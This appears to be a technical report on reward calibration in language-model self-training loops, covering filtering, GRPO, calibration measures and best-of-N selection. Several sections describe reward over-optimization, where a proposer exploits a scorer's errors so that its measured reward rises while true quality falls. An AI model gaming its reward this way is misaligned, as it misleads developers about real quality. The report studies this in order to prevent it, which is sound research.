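# Calibrating rewards for self-training loops that generate and filter many candidates

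## How a self-training loop with many candidates works

In a self-training loop, a language model produces the data for its own further training. The model writes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and a selection rule keeps some. Training on the kept attempts then makes the model more likely to write text like them. Developers use such loops because human-written solutions are scarce and expensive, especially in mathematics and programming, whereas a model can write thousands of attempts for the cost of computing time.

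In this report, the proposer is the model that generates attempts, called candidates. The scorer is whatever assigns the reward, which may be a number or a verdict. The filter is the rule for keeping or discarding candidates based on their scores, and the candidates it keeps are the survivors. A round is one pass of generating, scoring, filtering and training. The reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the developer wants, such as a sound proof or a working program, and it determines what the model learns next.

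### One round, step by step

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, describe a loop with few moving parts. They start from 53,125 mathematics questions and ignore the reference answers that came with them. For each question a small open model, Qwen3-4B, writes eight solutions. The same model then judges every solution in three stages: it reconstructs the question from the solution and compares the result with the original, it checks facts and logic, and it checks correctness. Each stage runs five times, and a solution survives only if all the verdicts are favourable. Lee and Liang then fine-tune the model on the survivors, which means that they continue its training so that it imitates them. They stop after one round. Many other loops hand the updated model back to the first step, and in that general form the procedure looks like this:

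```
Inputs: proposer P0, prompts, scorer r, threshold T, number of candidates N

for round t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    D = empty training set
    for each prompt x
        sample candidates y1 ... yN from Pt
            # error: candidates of a kind the scorer rates badly
        compute a score si = r(x, yi) for each candidate
            # error: a score above or below the true quality
        add (x, yi) to D if si >= T
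            # error: bad candidates survive, good ones drop out
    train Pt on D to obtain P(t+1)
            # error: the mistakes among the survivors become more likely
    optional: retrain r on labels that r itself produced
            # error: the scorer's mistakes return to it as evidence
```

An error can enter before scoring, because the proposer determines which candidates the scorer rates. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-STAR* that a reward model cannot reliably rank candidates that stray far from the data it was trained on. If a wrong solution survives filtering, the proposer is trained on it just as it would be on a correct one, and writes such solutions more often in the next round.

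The optional last step is a second way the error can re-enter the loop. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) train a scorer on 15% of a human-labelled dataset and let it label the rest. They then retrain it on the pairs in which it is confident, and use the retrained scorer to train a language model. The confidence threshold is modest in the early phase, when a pair qualifies if one answer has an estimated probability of being good above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. The method worked in their experiments, with an average gain of 7.88% over scorers trained on the seed data alone, but the scorer is still retrained on any of its own wrong labels that meet the threshold.

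### What the proposer writes and what scores it

In the most common case, which most of the evidence concerns, the candidates are answers to a fixed prompt. The proposer may also write the tasks. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) has a model generate questions together with answers and then applies two filters. The first keeps a question only if the answer stays the same without the context in which the model wrote the question, and does not depend on the question's exact wording. The second discards questions that the model in training already solves reliably, since they would teach it little. Scoring a task differs from scoring an answer because a model can answer a flawed question confidently. R-Zero and Dr. Zero, which later sections discuss, also train a solver on tasks that a model writes. In a third family of loops, the candidates are edits to an instruction or a program, and the loop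 keeps an edit if the new version performs better on a set of test items.

Scorers differ mainly in the information they need. A checker returns pass or fail after comparing a final answer with a known one, or after running a program against unit tests, which are small automatic trials of the program's behaviour. A reward model is trained to give each candidate a numerical score. Developers commonly fit one to pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which rate the whole response, from process reward models, which rate each step of the reasoning.

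When there is no known answer, the loop can treat the most common answer among the candidates as correct (a pseudo-label). It can also use a language model, often the proposer itself, as a judge. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds all of these methods in use, along with filters that check responses against written safety principles. It identifies filter quality as a critical bottleneck, particularly when the same model both generates and judges.

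### From scores to training

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which draws N candidates for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Every prompt then contributes one candidate to the training data, even when all N are wrong. A threshold may instead keep twenty candidates for an easy prompt and none for a hard one, so its strictness affects both the quality and the amount of training data. Zeng and colleagues give an example with 64 candidates, 16 of them correct. Keeping all 64 retains every correct answer but makes the data only 25% correct, while keeping just two correct ones gives perfect data but too little of it. Lee and Liang found in practice that with few candidates per question, stricter judging could leave too few solutions to train on.

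Scores can also sort candidates into preference pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization, derived in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), trains on such pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. It raises the probability of the better candidate relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. If the scorer ranks a pair in the wrong order, training pushes the model toward the worse candidate and away from the better one.

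The remaining use is the policy gradient, the standard tool of reinforcement learning for language models. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here it is the proposer, which writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each possible token a probability. A policy-gradient update takes a response the model has just written and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in it more likely if the reward was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the advantage, the reward minus a baseline:

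advantage = R(x, y) − b(x)

The baseline b(x) stands for the reward one would expect on prompt x. Without one, a mediocre answer to an easy question would earn a bigger push than a brilliant answer to a hard one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm, trains an additional model to estimate this expectation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with that model and takes the baseline from the other candidates for the same prompt:

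advantage of candidate i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a checker scores eight answers, giving a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and two pass. The mean of these eight rewards is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. If only one passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65. A passing answer therefore gets the largest advantage when it is the only one, even if the checker passed it by mistake.

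Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, show that filtering and reinforcement learning have a common form. Both aim at a new proposer that reweights the old one:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × w(score of y)

For a threshold filter, the weight w is 1 for candidates above the threshold and 0 for those below it. For reinforcement learning with a penalty on drifting from the old model, w is exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exponential makes this training sensitive to errors in the score. With β at 0.1, a score that is 0.2 too high multiplies a candidate's weight by about 7.4.

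### Where the loop came from

The pattern became familiar through *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman and colleagues prompted a model with a few worked examples, had it write out reasoning for many questions, and fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting model performed about as well as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. The method's limits still apply. The starting model must do better than chance, and the method failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic. On questions with only two possible answers, bad reasoning often reaches the right answer and passes the filter.

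Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) kept the core of this recipe. It sampled many solutions per problem, rejected those with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned on the rest. ReST, from the same year, replaced the answer key with a learned reward model and trained repeatedly on the high-scoring samples. Self-rewarding language models (2024) had the model judge its own responses and turned the judgments into preference pairs for the next round.

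By 2025 and 2026 much of this work had moved to online reinforcement learning, which alternates quickly between scoring fresh candidates and updating the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe GRPO as widely used for mathematical reasoning and list several successors, including DAPO and GSPO. DAPO changes how the algorithm samples prompts and limits its updates, while GSPO applies those limits to whole responses instead of single tokens. Filter-and-imitate loops are also still in use, as Lee and Liang's work shows. Some researchers now directly train a model's ability to judge answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to check its own solutions, and reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 20.2% to 22.7%.

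### Why selection can improve a model at all

A model can learn from its own output partly because judging can be easier than producing. Liu, Shi and Sun observe that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three versions of this generation-verification gap: factual (recognizing a name is easier than recalling it), computational (as in the sudoku), and aesthetic (a reader may know good prose but be unable to write it).

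A model that solves a problem in two out of eight attempts can already produce a correct solution. Training on the selected attempts also shifts probability from the six failures towards the two successes, so a single attempt succeeds more often afterwards.

Song and colleagues define the gap as the average true quality of the proposer's outputs after reweighting by the scorer, minus the average before. A round improves the model by at least this gap, minus any loss from imperfectly imitating the reweighted outputs during training. The gap is positive if weight and true quality are positively correlated across the candidates for each prompt, which requires those candidates to differ in quality. Measuring the gap before training also helps avoid misinterpreting gains. In their experiments, two models improved by more than the gap in the first round, and the excess came from learning to put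 answers in the required format.

In the same experiments, the gap varied with the model and task. In grade-school and competition mathematics, it was zero or negative for the smallest models under nearly every method of judging. In four-by-four sudoku, where checking should be easy, only the largest models had a substantial gap. For one of them, Qwen-2 72B, filtering raised accuracy from about 9% to about 26%. When the researchers ran the loop repeatedly on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models then solved more problems than before when given one attempt, but fewer when given many, which suggests that the loop had made some answers more likely and rarer correct ones less likely.

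On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found a gap below one percentage point for every model they tested in the Qwen-2 family. But when Davidson and colleagues taught eight models invented facts, the models could recognize a fact before they could recall it, so a gap opened and usually closed again with further training. Davidson's models had to reject wrong answers that the researchers supplied, though, while Song's had to reject their own wrong answers, which they are likely to find plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a judge in that state would pass outdated answers.

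How much the filter matters is still in some dispute. In Lee and Liang's coding experiments, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, while the eight-candidate, five-verdict filter raised its scores on two test sets from 45.1% to 49.0% and from 37.5% to 41.9%. They also cite Simple Self-Distillation, a method that improved code generation by training on unchecked output. So training without a filter does not always harm the model, but developers cannot rely on that.

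Drawing more candidates raises the chance that at least one is correct. If a proposer solves a problem once in twenty attempts, eight candidates include a correct one about a third of the time, and 64 candidates do about 96% of the time. But those 64 contain, on average, about three correct answers and 61 wrong ones. A checker that keeps every correct answer and passes just 5% of the wrong ones will keep about three of each, so half of the training data for that problem will be wrong. On a problem that the proposer solves half the time, the same checker produces data that is about 95% correct. The checker therefore has to reject a larger share of wrong answers on hard problems to produce equally accurate data.

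## What it means for a reward to be calibrated

A reward is calibrated when the quality a score indicates matches the true quality of the candidates that receive it. Calibration covers several properties, and a reward can have some without the others. Which ones matter depends on how the loop uses the scores.

Correct ranking within a prompt means that the better of two answers to the same question gets the higher score, by any margin. A common scale across prompts means that a score of 3 indicates the same quality on a geometry problem as on a history question. Scores work as probabilities if, for example, 80% of the candidates that score 0.8 are correct. Accuracy among the survivors covers only the candidates the filter keeps, and it can differ from accuracy over everything the proposer wrote.

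A scorer can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a scorer gives every answer to a question the proposer's success rate on that question, so if the proposer gets a question right 80% of the time, every answer to it scores 0.8. These scores are exact probabilities on a common scale, but best-of-N would pick at random because all N answers to a question tie. Another scorer might give 0.02 to every correct answer and 0.01 to every wrong one. It ranks answers perfectly, but anyone who read its scores as probabilities would conclude that nearly all the proposer's answers are wrong.

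### Measuring whether scores are probabilities

Two measures are standard. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts candidates into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its members that are correct:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all candidates) × |average score − share correct|

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between score and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one:

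Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Take ten candidates with three distinct scores:

| Score | Candidates | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. For the Brier score, each of the three correct candidates at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and the wrong one contributes 0.81, for a total of 0.84. The two candidates at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, and the group at 0.1 adds another 0.84. The sum is 2.18, and dividing by the ten candidates gives a Brier score of 0.218.

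The average score in this table is 0.5, and exactly half of the candidates are correct, so checking the overall average would not reveal a problem. But a filter that accepts scores of 0.8 and above keeps the top group, where the average score is 0.9 and only 75% of candidates are correct. The errors from overrating candidates at the top and underrating those at the bottom cancel in the overall average, but they no longer cancel after filtering because the filter discards the underrated candidates.

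A scorer that gave all ten candidates 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, although it could not tell a good candidate from a bad one. Its Brier score would be 0.25, worse than the original 0.218. If the scorer gave each group its observed share correct (0.75, 0.5 and 0.25), the ECE would also be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.200. So 0.018 of the original Brier score comes from miscalibration, and the remaining 0.200 comes from giving right and wrong answers the same score.

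A Brier score also depends on how often the proposer succeeds. Always predicting the success rate p gives a score of p(1 − p), which is low when success is rare, even though the prediction ignores the solution. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a small predictor, called a critic, to a language model's internal activations. One version estimates whether a partial solution to a mathematics problem will end in a correct answer. Its Brier score over 29,875 partial solutions was 0.101, which is not far below the 0.122 of a constant prediction. A constant prediction with that score corresponds to a success rate of about 14%.

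ECE depends on where the analyst draws the group boundaries, and opposite errors within a group cancel. It is also unreliable on small samples. If four candidates each have a 0.9 chance of being correct, three or fewer will be correct about a third of the time, so the ten candidates above are too few to prove that a scorer is miscalibrated.

### Why pairwise training leaves each prompt's level open

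For reward models fitted to pairs of compared answers, the usual model of the data is Bradley-Terry, which Liu and colleagues set out in their statistical survey of learning from human feedback. Each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the difference between two rewards gives the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

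The developer fits the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely. This means maximizing the likelihood, the product of these probabilities over all comparisons. Now add to every reward a constant c(x) that may differ from prompt to prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so both receive the same constant, and it cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

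Changing c(x) does not change any factor in the likelihood. A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore leaves 10,000 constants undetermined, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not determine them. Liu and colleagues make this point for a single constant added to all rewards. They conclude that developers must either impose a normalization or interpret the reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it yields.

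The linear case shows why comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine the reward's overall level for that prompt. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic or length, has the same value for both answers, so its difference is always zero and the data cannot determine its weight. Training still produces some value, which depends on the starting parameters and on how the network generalizes from one prompt to another. The resulting levels may happen to be sensible, but the comparisons do not ensure this.

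Differences between rewards do have a meaning. A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of σ(2), about 88%, that a person prefers the answer with the higher reward, though both answers may still be wrong.

The free constants cause trouble for a filter with one global threshold. Suppose two prompts each have a good answer and a bad one, and the reward model's level happens to be high for prompt A and low for prompt B:

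| Candidate | True quality | Score | Threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first answer | good | 4 | keep |
| Prompt A, second answer | bad | 2 | keep |
| Prompt B, first answer | good | −2 | reject |
| Prompt B, second answer | bad | −4 | reject |

The reward model ranks both pairs correctly and by the same margin, but the filter keeps a bad answer to A and rejects a good answer to B. No other threshold fixes both mistakes, because the bad answer to A scores higher than the good answer to B. A threshold high enough to exclude the bad answer to A leaves no answers to B.

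Methods that compare candidates only within a prompt avoid the problem. Best-of-N and preference pairs use only the order of the scores. GRPO subtracts the mean of the group's rewards, which removes the constant, so the advantages for A and B are identical. A developer can likewise subtract each prompt's average score before applying a threshold. But the subtraction also hides when every answer to a prompt is bad, so the least bad of eight wrong answers looks like a good one.

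### What a change of scale alters

A strictly increasing rescaling replaces each score s with g(s), where g always keeps the higher of two scores higher. Examples include doubling every score and applying the sigmoid σ to it. Such a rescaling does not change which candidate best-of-N selects, because the highest score stays the highest. It also does not change accuracy on ranked pairs.

A threshold filter, by contrast, can keep different candidates if the scores are rescaled but the threshold stays at 0.8. Moving the threshold to g(0.8) restores the original set if the same g applies to every prompt. If the rescaling differs between prompts, as with the free constants of Bradley-Terry, a single threshold generally cannot restore it.

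Applying the same rescaling to every score can change which proposer has the higher average across prompts. Suppose one proposer scores 0 and 5 on two prompts while another scores 2 on both. The first has the higher average (2.5 against 2). Applying σ turns the first proposer's scores into 0.5 and 0.993, which average about 0.75, while the second's average becomes about 0.88. A developer who tracks mean reward over rounds could therefore see progress on one scale and decline on the other.

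Sums of rewards are just as sensitive. Say one answer scores 2 for correctness and 1 for style, and another scores 1 and 3. The second has the higher total, 4 to 3. If the correctness scores triple, the first has the higher total, 7 to 6, although each reward still ranks the two answers as before.

Singh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on sums with GRPO and added a second signal that credited each part of a solution according to how much it raised the estimated chance of success. With this signal at a weight of 1 or less, accuracy was equivalent to that of ordinary GRPO within three percentage points. At a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower. By their test, the second signal still pointed in the right direction, so checking the signal alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

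Rescaling can also alter policy-gradient training. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a uniform stretch of the scores but not an uneven one. Three answers with scores 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the best answer's score rises from 2 to 10, the order stays the same, but the advantages become −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41. Training now pushes down the middle answer, which previously had zero advantage.

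The requirements differ by use:

| Use of the score | What the score must get right | What does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, preference pairs | Ranking within each prompt | A constant per prompt, or any strictly increasing rescaling |
| Policy gradient with a baseline per prompt | Size of the differences within each prompt | A constant per prompt |
| One threshold for all prompts | Common scale across prompts | One rescaling for all prompts, if the threshold moves with it |
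| Sum of several rewards, compared within a prompt | Relative size of the differences in each reward | A constant per prompt |
| Choosing prompts near a target success rate | Probabilities | Errors too small to change the choice |
| Estimating how much of the training data is correct | Accuracy among the survivors | Errors on discarded candidates |

### When a perfect ranking trains slowly

Policy gradients require more of a reward than a correct ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model puts in the right order. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the answers that the current proposer writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers, so it measures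 how far apart the proposer's likely answers score.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on training time. The time until the expected reward has risen by a set amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The limit holds for both the reward model's score and true quality. If all likely answers have nearly the same reward, each reward is close to the baseline and the update is small. Razin and colleagues also prove that the gradient cannot grow quickly from this state, because its rate of change is small too.

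Suppose the proposer writes four answers with equal probability. One scorer ranks them perfectly, giving them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 from worst to best. A second scorer gives the same answers 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, which puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order. The variance of the scores is about 0.000125 for the first scorer and 0.13 for the second, roughly a thousand times larger. The lower limit on training time is about ten times higher with the scorer that ranks perfectly.

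Multiplying the first scorer's rewards by 33 would solve the problem in this example. But putting reward models on the same overall scale doesn't fix one that spreads its scores widely over answers the proposer almost never writes and gives nearly equal scores to the ones it does write. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long to improve true quality, while an almost completely inaccurate one improves it fast. The inaccurate model ranks most pairs wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher reward than all others. This result, unlike the lower limit, assumes a simplified proposer with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

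They then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A strong existing reward model stood in for human judgment and supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the proposer's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth reward kept the gold ranking exactly but squeezed the scores together. The table gives three of the five trained models and the two perfect rankings, after Razin and colleagues had put all rewards on one scale:

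| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the proposer's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the proposer's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

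The squeezed reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward model even outperformed training on the gold reward. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was weak or negative, but the comparison included only a handful of rewards, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship depends on which reward models one includes.

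Accuracy still matters in longer training. With the learned reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall, as the proposer exploited their errors. Training with the more accurate rewards also typically reached a given level of true quality with less drift from the original model. Inaccuracy is therefore likely to do more harm in a self-training loop that runs for many rounds than in these short runs.

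The result's importance for GRPO is less clear. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform compression of one prompt's rewards, so the four scores between 0.50 and 0.53 would produce advantages of normal size. The division does not correct uneven compression, and it amplifies any noise in the scores along with the real differences. Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with GRPO and think their conclusions apply to it.

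In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model picks the truly best of the N candidates, and no other scorer can do better. The squeezed reward, which made policy-gradient training slow, would be an ideal filter for a loop that imitates the best of N.

### What reward benchmarks predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with ranked answers. This accuracy doesn't measure whether the reward has a common scale across prompts, because each comparison stays within one prompt and the free constants cancel. The ranked answers also come from models other than the proposer. In the experiment with Pythia, the reward model with 76.2% accuracy on the dataset's answers was right on only 58.7% of pairs the proposer wrote. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this gap gave poor training results and tended to cause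 over-optimization.

They also trained several language models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with each of four public reward models, which scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Which reward model worked best depended on the language model being trained, and the most accurate was not always the most effective. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance throughout and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for that rise to carry over to true quality.

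Two other benchmarks try to link their scores to results after training. Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE (2024), trained language models with different reward models, collected human votes on the results through a public comparison platform, and looked for the measurements that best predicted those votes. In most of RewardBench 2 (2025), a reward model has to pick one correct answer out of four, which resembles best-of-N with a small N. RewardBench 2 reports that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-N performance but more loosely with the results of PPO training, where a high score did not guarantee a good result if the reward model and the proposer came from different base models. That fits the theory of Razin and colleagues, in which the effect of policy-gradient training depends on the proposer as well as the reward. A benchmark score is therefore a better guide to choosing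 a best-of-N filter than to choosing a reward for reinforcement learning. For either purpose, the proposer's own answers make a better test set than the benchmark's.

### Calibration before and after a filter

A predictor that is calibrated on all items may be miscalibrated on the items that a filter selects. Singh and colleagues compare the two cases directly, using a filter that chooses prompts instead of answers. Before each training step, a critic predicts the proposer's success rate on 24 prompts. The filter keeps the six whose predictions are closest to 1/2, because prompts of medium difficulty seldom produce the all-right or all-wrong groups that give GRPO no signal. It then adds two at random. In control runs, the same kind of critic made predictions, but training used eight prompts drawn at random from the 24.

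| Model | Actual minus predicted success, random prompts | Actual minus predicted success, filtered prompts | Correlation, random prompts | Correlation, filtered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.14 points | −0.05 points | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.13 points | −0.24 points | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.17 points | +0.08 points | 0.68 | 0.48 |

On all three models, the average prediction stayed within a quarter of a point of the average success rate, with or without the filter. But the filter lowered the correlation between a prompt's prediction and the proposer's success on it. Singh and colleagues attribute this to most filtered prompts having predictions near 1/2, which leaves less variation to predict. In two further settings, the proposer succeeded on filtered prompts 1.2 and 0.9 points more often than predicted, but neither setting had control runs, so it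 is unclear whether the filter caused the gap.

The comparison covers only averages, in which opposite errors can cancel, as they did among the ten candidates with an ECE of 0.12. Its filter also takes predictions from the middle of the range. A filter that keeps the highest scores tends to select overestimates, so the candidates it keeps may be much less well calibrated than these prompts.

This filter needs real probabilities, because rescaling the predictions would change which prompts lie nearest to 1/2. If a critic predicted 0.5 for prompts on which the proposer succeeds only a quarter of the time, the filter would select hard prompts. Singh and colleagues produced much the same selection by moving the target from 1/2 to 0.25 on the two models where the filter had raised accuracy, by 1.7 and 0.8 points. Accuracy fell 2.8 and 1.0 points below that of the filter aimed at 1/2, which erased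 both gains. Moving the target to 0.85, which they tried on Qwen3-0.6B, made almost no difference, so on that model a critic that overestimates success would do more harm than one that underestimates it.

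## How picking the highest-scored candidate magnifies reward error

A candidate can win a best-of-N selection because it is good, because the scorer overrates it, or both. So even if the scorer's errors average zero across all the proposer's outputs, it will overrate the winners, and by more as N grows. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

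### A worked case with Gaussian noise

Let each candidate's true quality R follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer adds independent normal noise ε, also with mean 0 and variance 1:

S = R + ε

Variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

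To find how much of that score is quality, look for the number k that leaves R − kS uncorrelated with S:

Cov(R − kS, S) = Var(R) − k × (Var(R) + Var(ε)) = 0

k = Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε))

R − kS is uncorrelated with S. Because R and S are jointly normal, it is also independent of S, and its average is zero at every score. A candidate with score s therefore has an expected quality of ks. The shrinkage factor k is 1/2 here, so the winner's quality is 1.25 on average, and the other 1.25 of its score is noise.

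| N | Largest of N standard normals | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

With a perfect scorer, the best of 16 would have a true quality of 1.77, so the noise lowers the winner's quality by about half a unit and also inflates its score. If the noise variance rises to 3, k falls to 1/4. The winner's score rises to 3.53 while its true quality drops to 0.88, so a high winning score can be a sign of a noisy scorer.

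The same factor applies to a threshold filter. With both variances at 1, a threshold of 2.5 keeps about 4% of candidates. Their average score is 3.07 and their average quality is 1.53.

Multiplying every score by k would make the scores accurate on average without changing which candidate wins. In this model, a larger N increases both the overestimate and the winner's true quality, so it never does harm.

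### When true quality falls

In practice, true quality often rises with N at first and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as an artificial gold standard, because human labels would have cost too much. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used the small models to select answers and the large one to score the selected answers.

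Their curves use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the proposer's own. For best-of-N it follows from N alone:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gain in gold reward follows

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

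where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak near N = 150 and would return to its starting level only at about 24 million candidates. Best-of-N moves away from the proposer slowly, since each doubling of N adds at most about 0.7 to the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimization, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger proposer gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score reached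 at a given divergence.

Gao and colleagues point out that if reward errors were Gaussian noise, quality would always rise with the score, so there would be no such peak. Real reward errors must therefore have some other structure.

Later work found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods such as direct preference optimization, which train no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimization. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used real answer keys instead of a gold reward model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics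 questions. Picking the answer that a reward model scored highest gave 79.3% accuracy at the best number of answers per problem, but only 71.5% at 512.

### Why only the top of the ranking matters

Whether quality falls depends on a small part of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give each candidate a quantile u, the share of the proposer's answers to the same prompt that score lower. Q(u) is the average true quality of candidates at that quantile. The winner's average quality is then

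V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

The weight N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the largest quantile among N candidates. A single candidate falls below quantile u with probability u, so all N do with probability u^N, whose derivative is N u^(N−1). The formula uses the candidates' ranks but not their scores, and one labelled pool of candidates is enough to estimate V for every N up to the pool's size.

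As N grows, the weight moves toward u = 1. The winner comes from the top 1/N of the distribution with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 64% for N = 16 and approaches 63% for large N. At N = 64, about half of winners come from the top 1%.

Suppose two scorers rank answers equally well except within the top 1%. When each picks its highest-scored answer from N candidates, their accuracy can differ by at most 1 − 0.99^N. This limit is 4 percentage points at N = 4, 47 at N = 64 and 92 at N = 256. A developer who tests a scorer with four candidates per prompt can therefore miss a defect that ruins selection from 256.

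An additional candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, and expected quality then changes by the difference in Q between their two quantiles. From this, Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can have no more turning points than Q(u). If average quality never falls as the score rises, increasing N never lowers V. If average quality rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or falls from the start, so a developer can stop at the first N where another candidate no longer helps. However, averaging over easy and hard prompts can produce several peaks even when each prompt has only one.

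### How the tail of the errors decides the outcome

Q(u) falls near the top when extreme scores are more often a sign of extreme error than of high quality. Take a proposer that answers correctly a quarter of the time. Correct answers have quality 1 and wrong ones 0, and the scorer adds an error. A score of 4 then requires an error of 3 if the answer is correct and an error of 4 if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

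odds that the answer is correct = (1/3) × (density of errors at 3) / (density of errors at 4)

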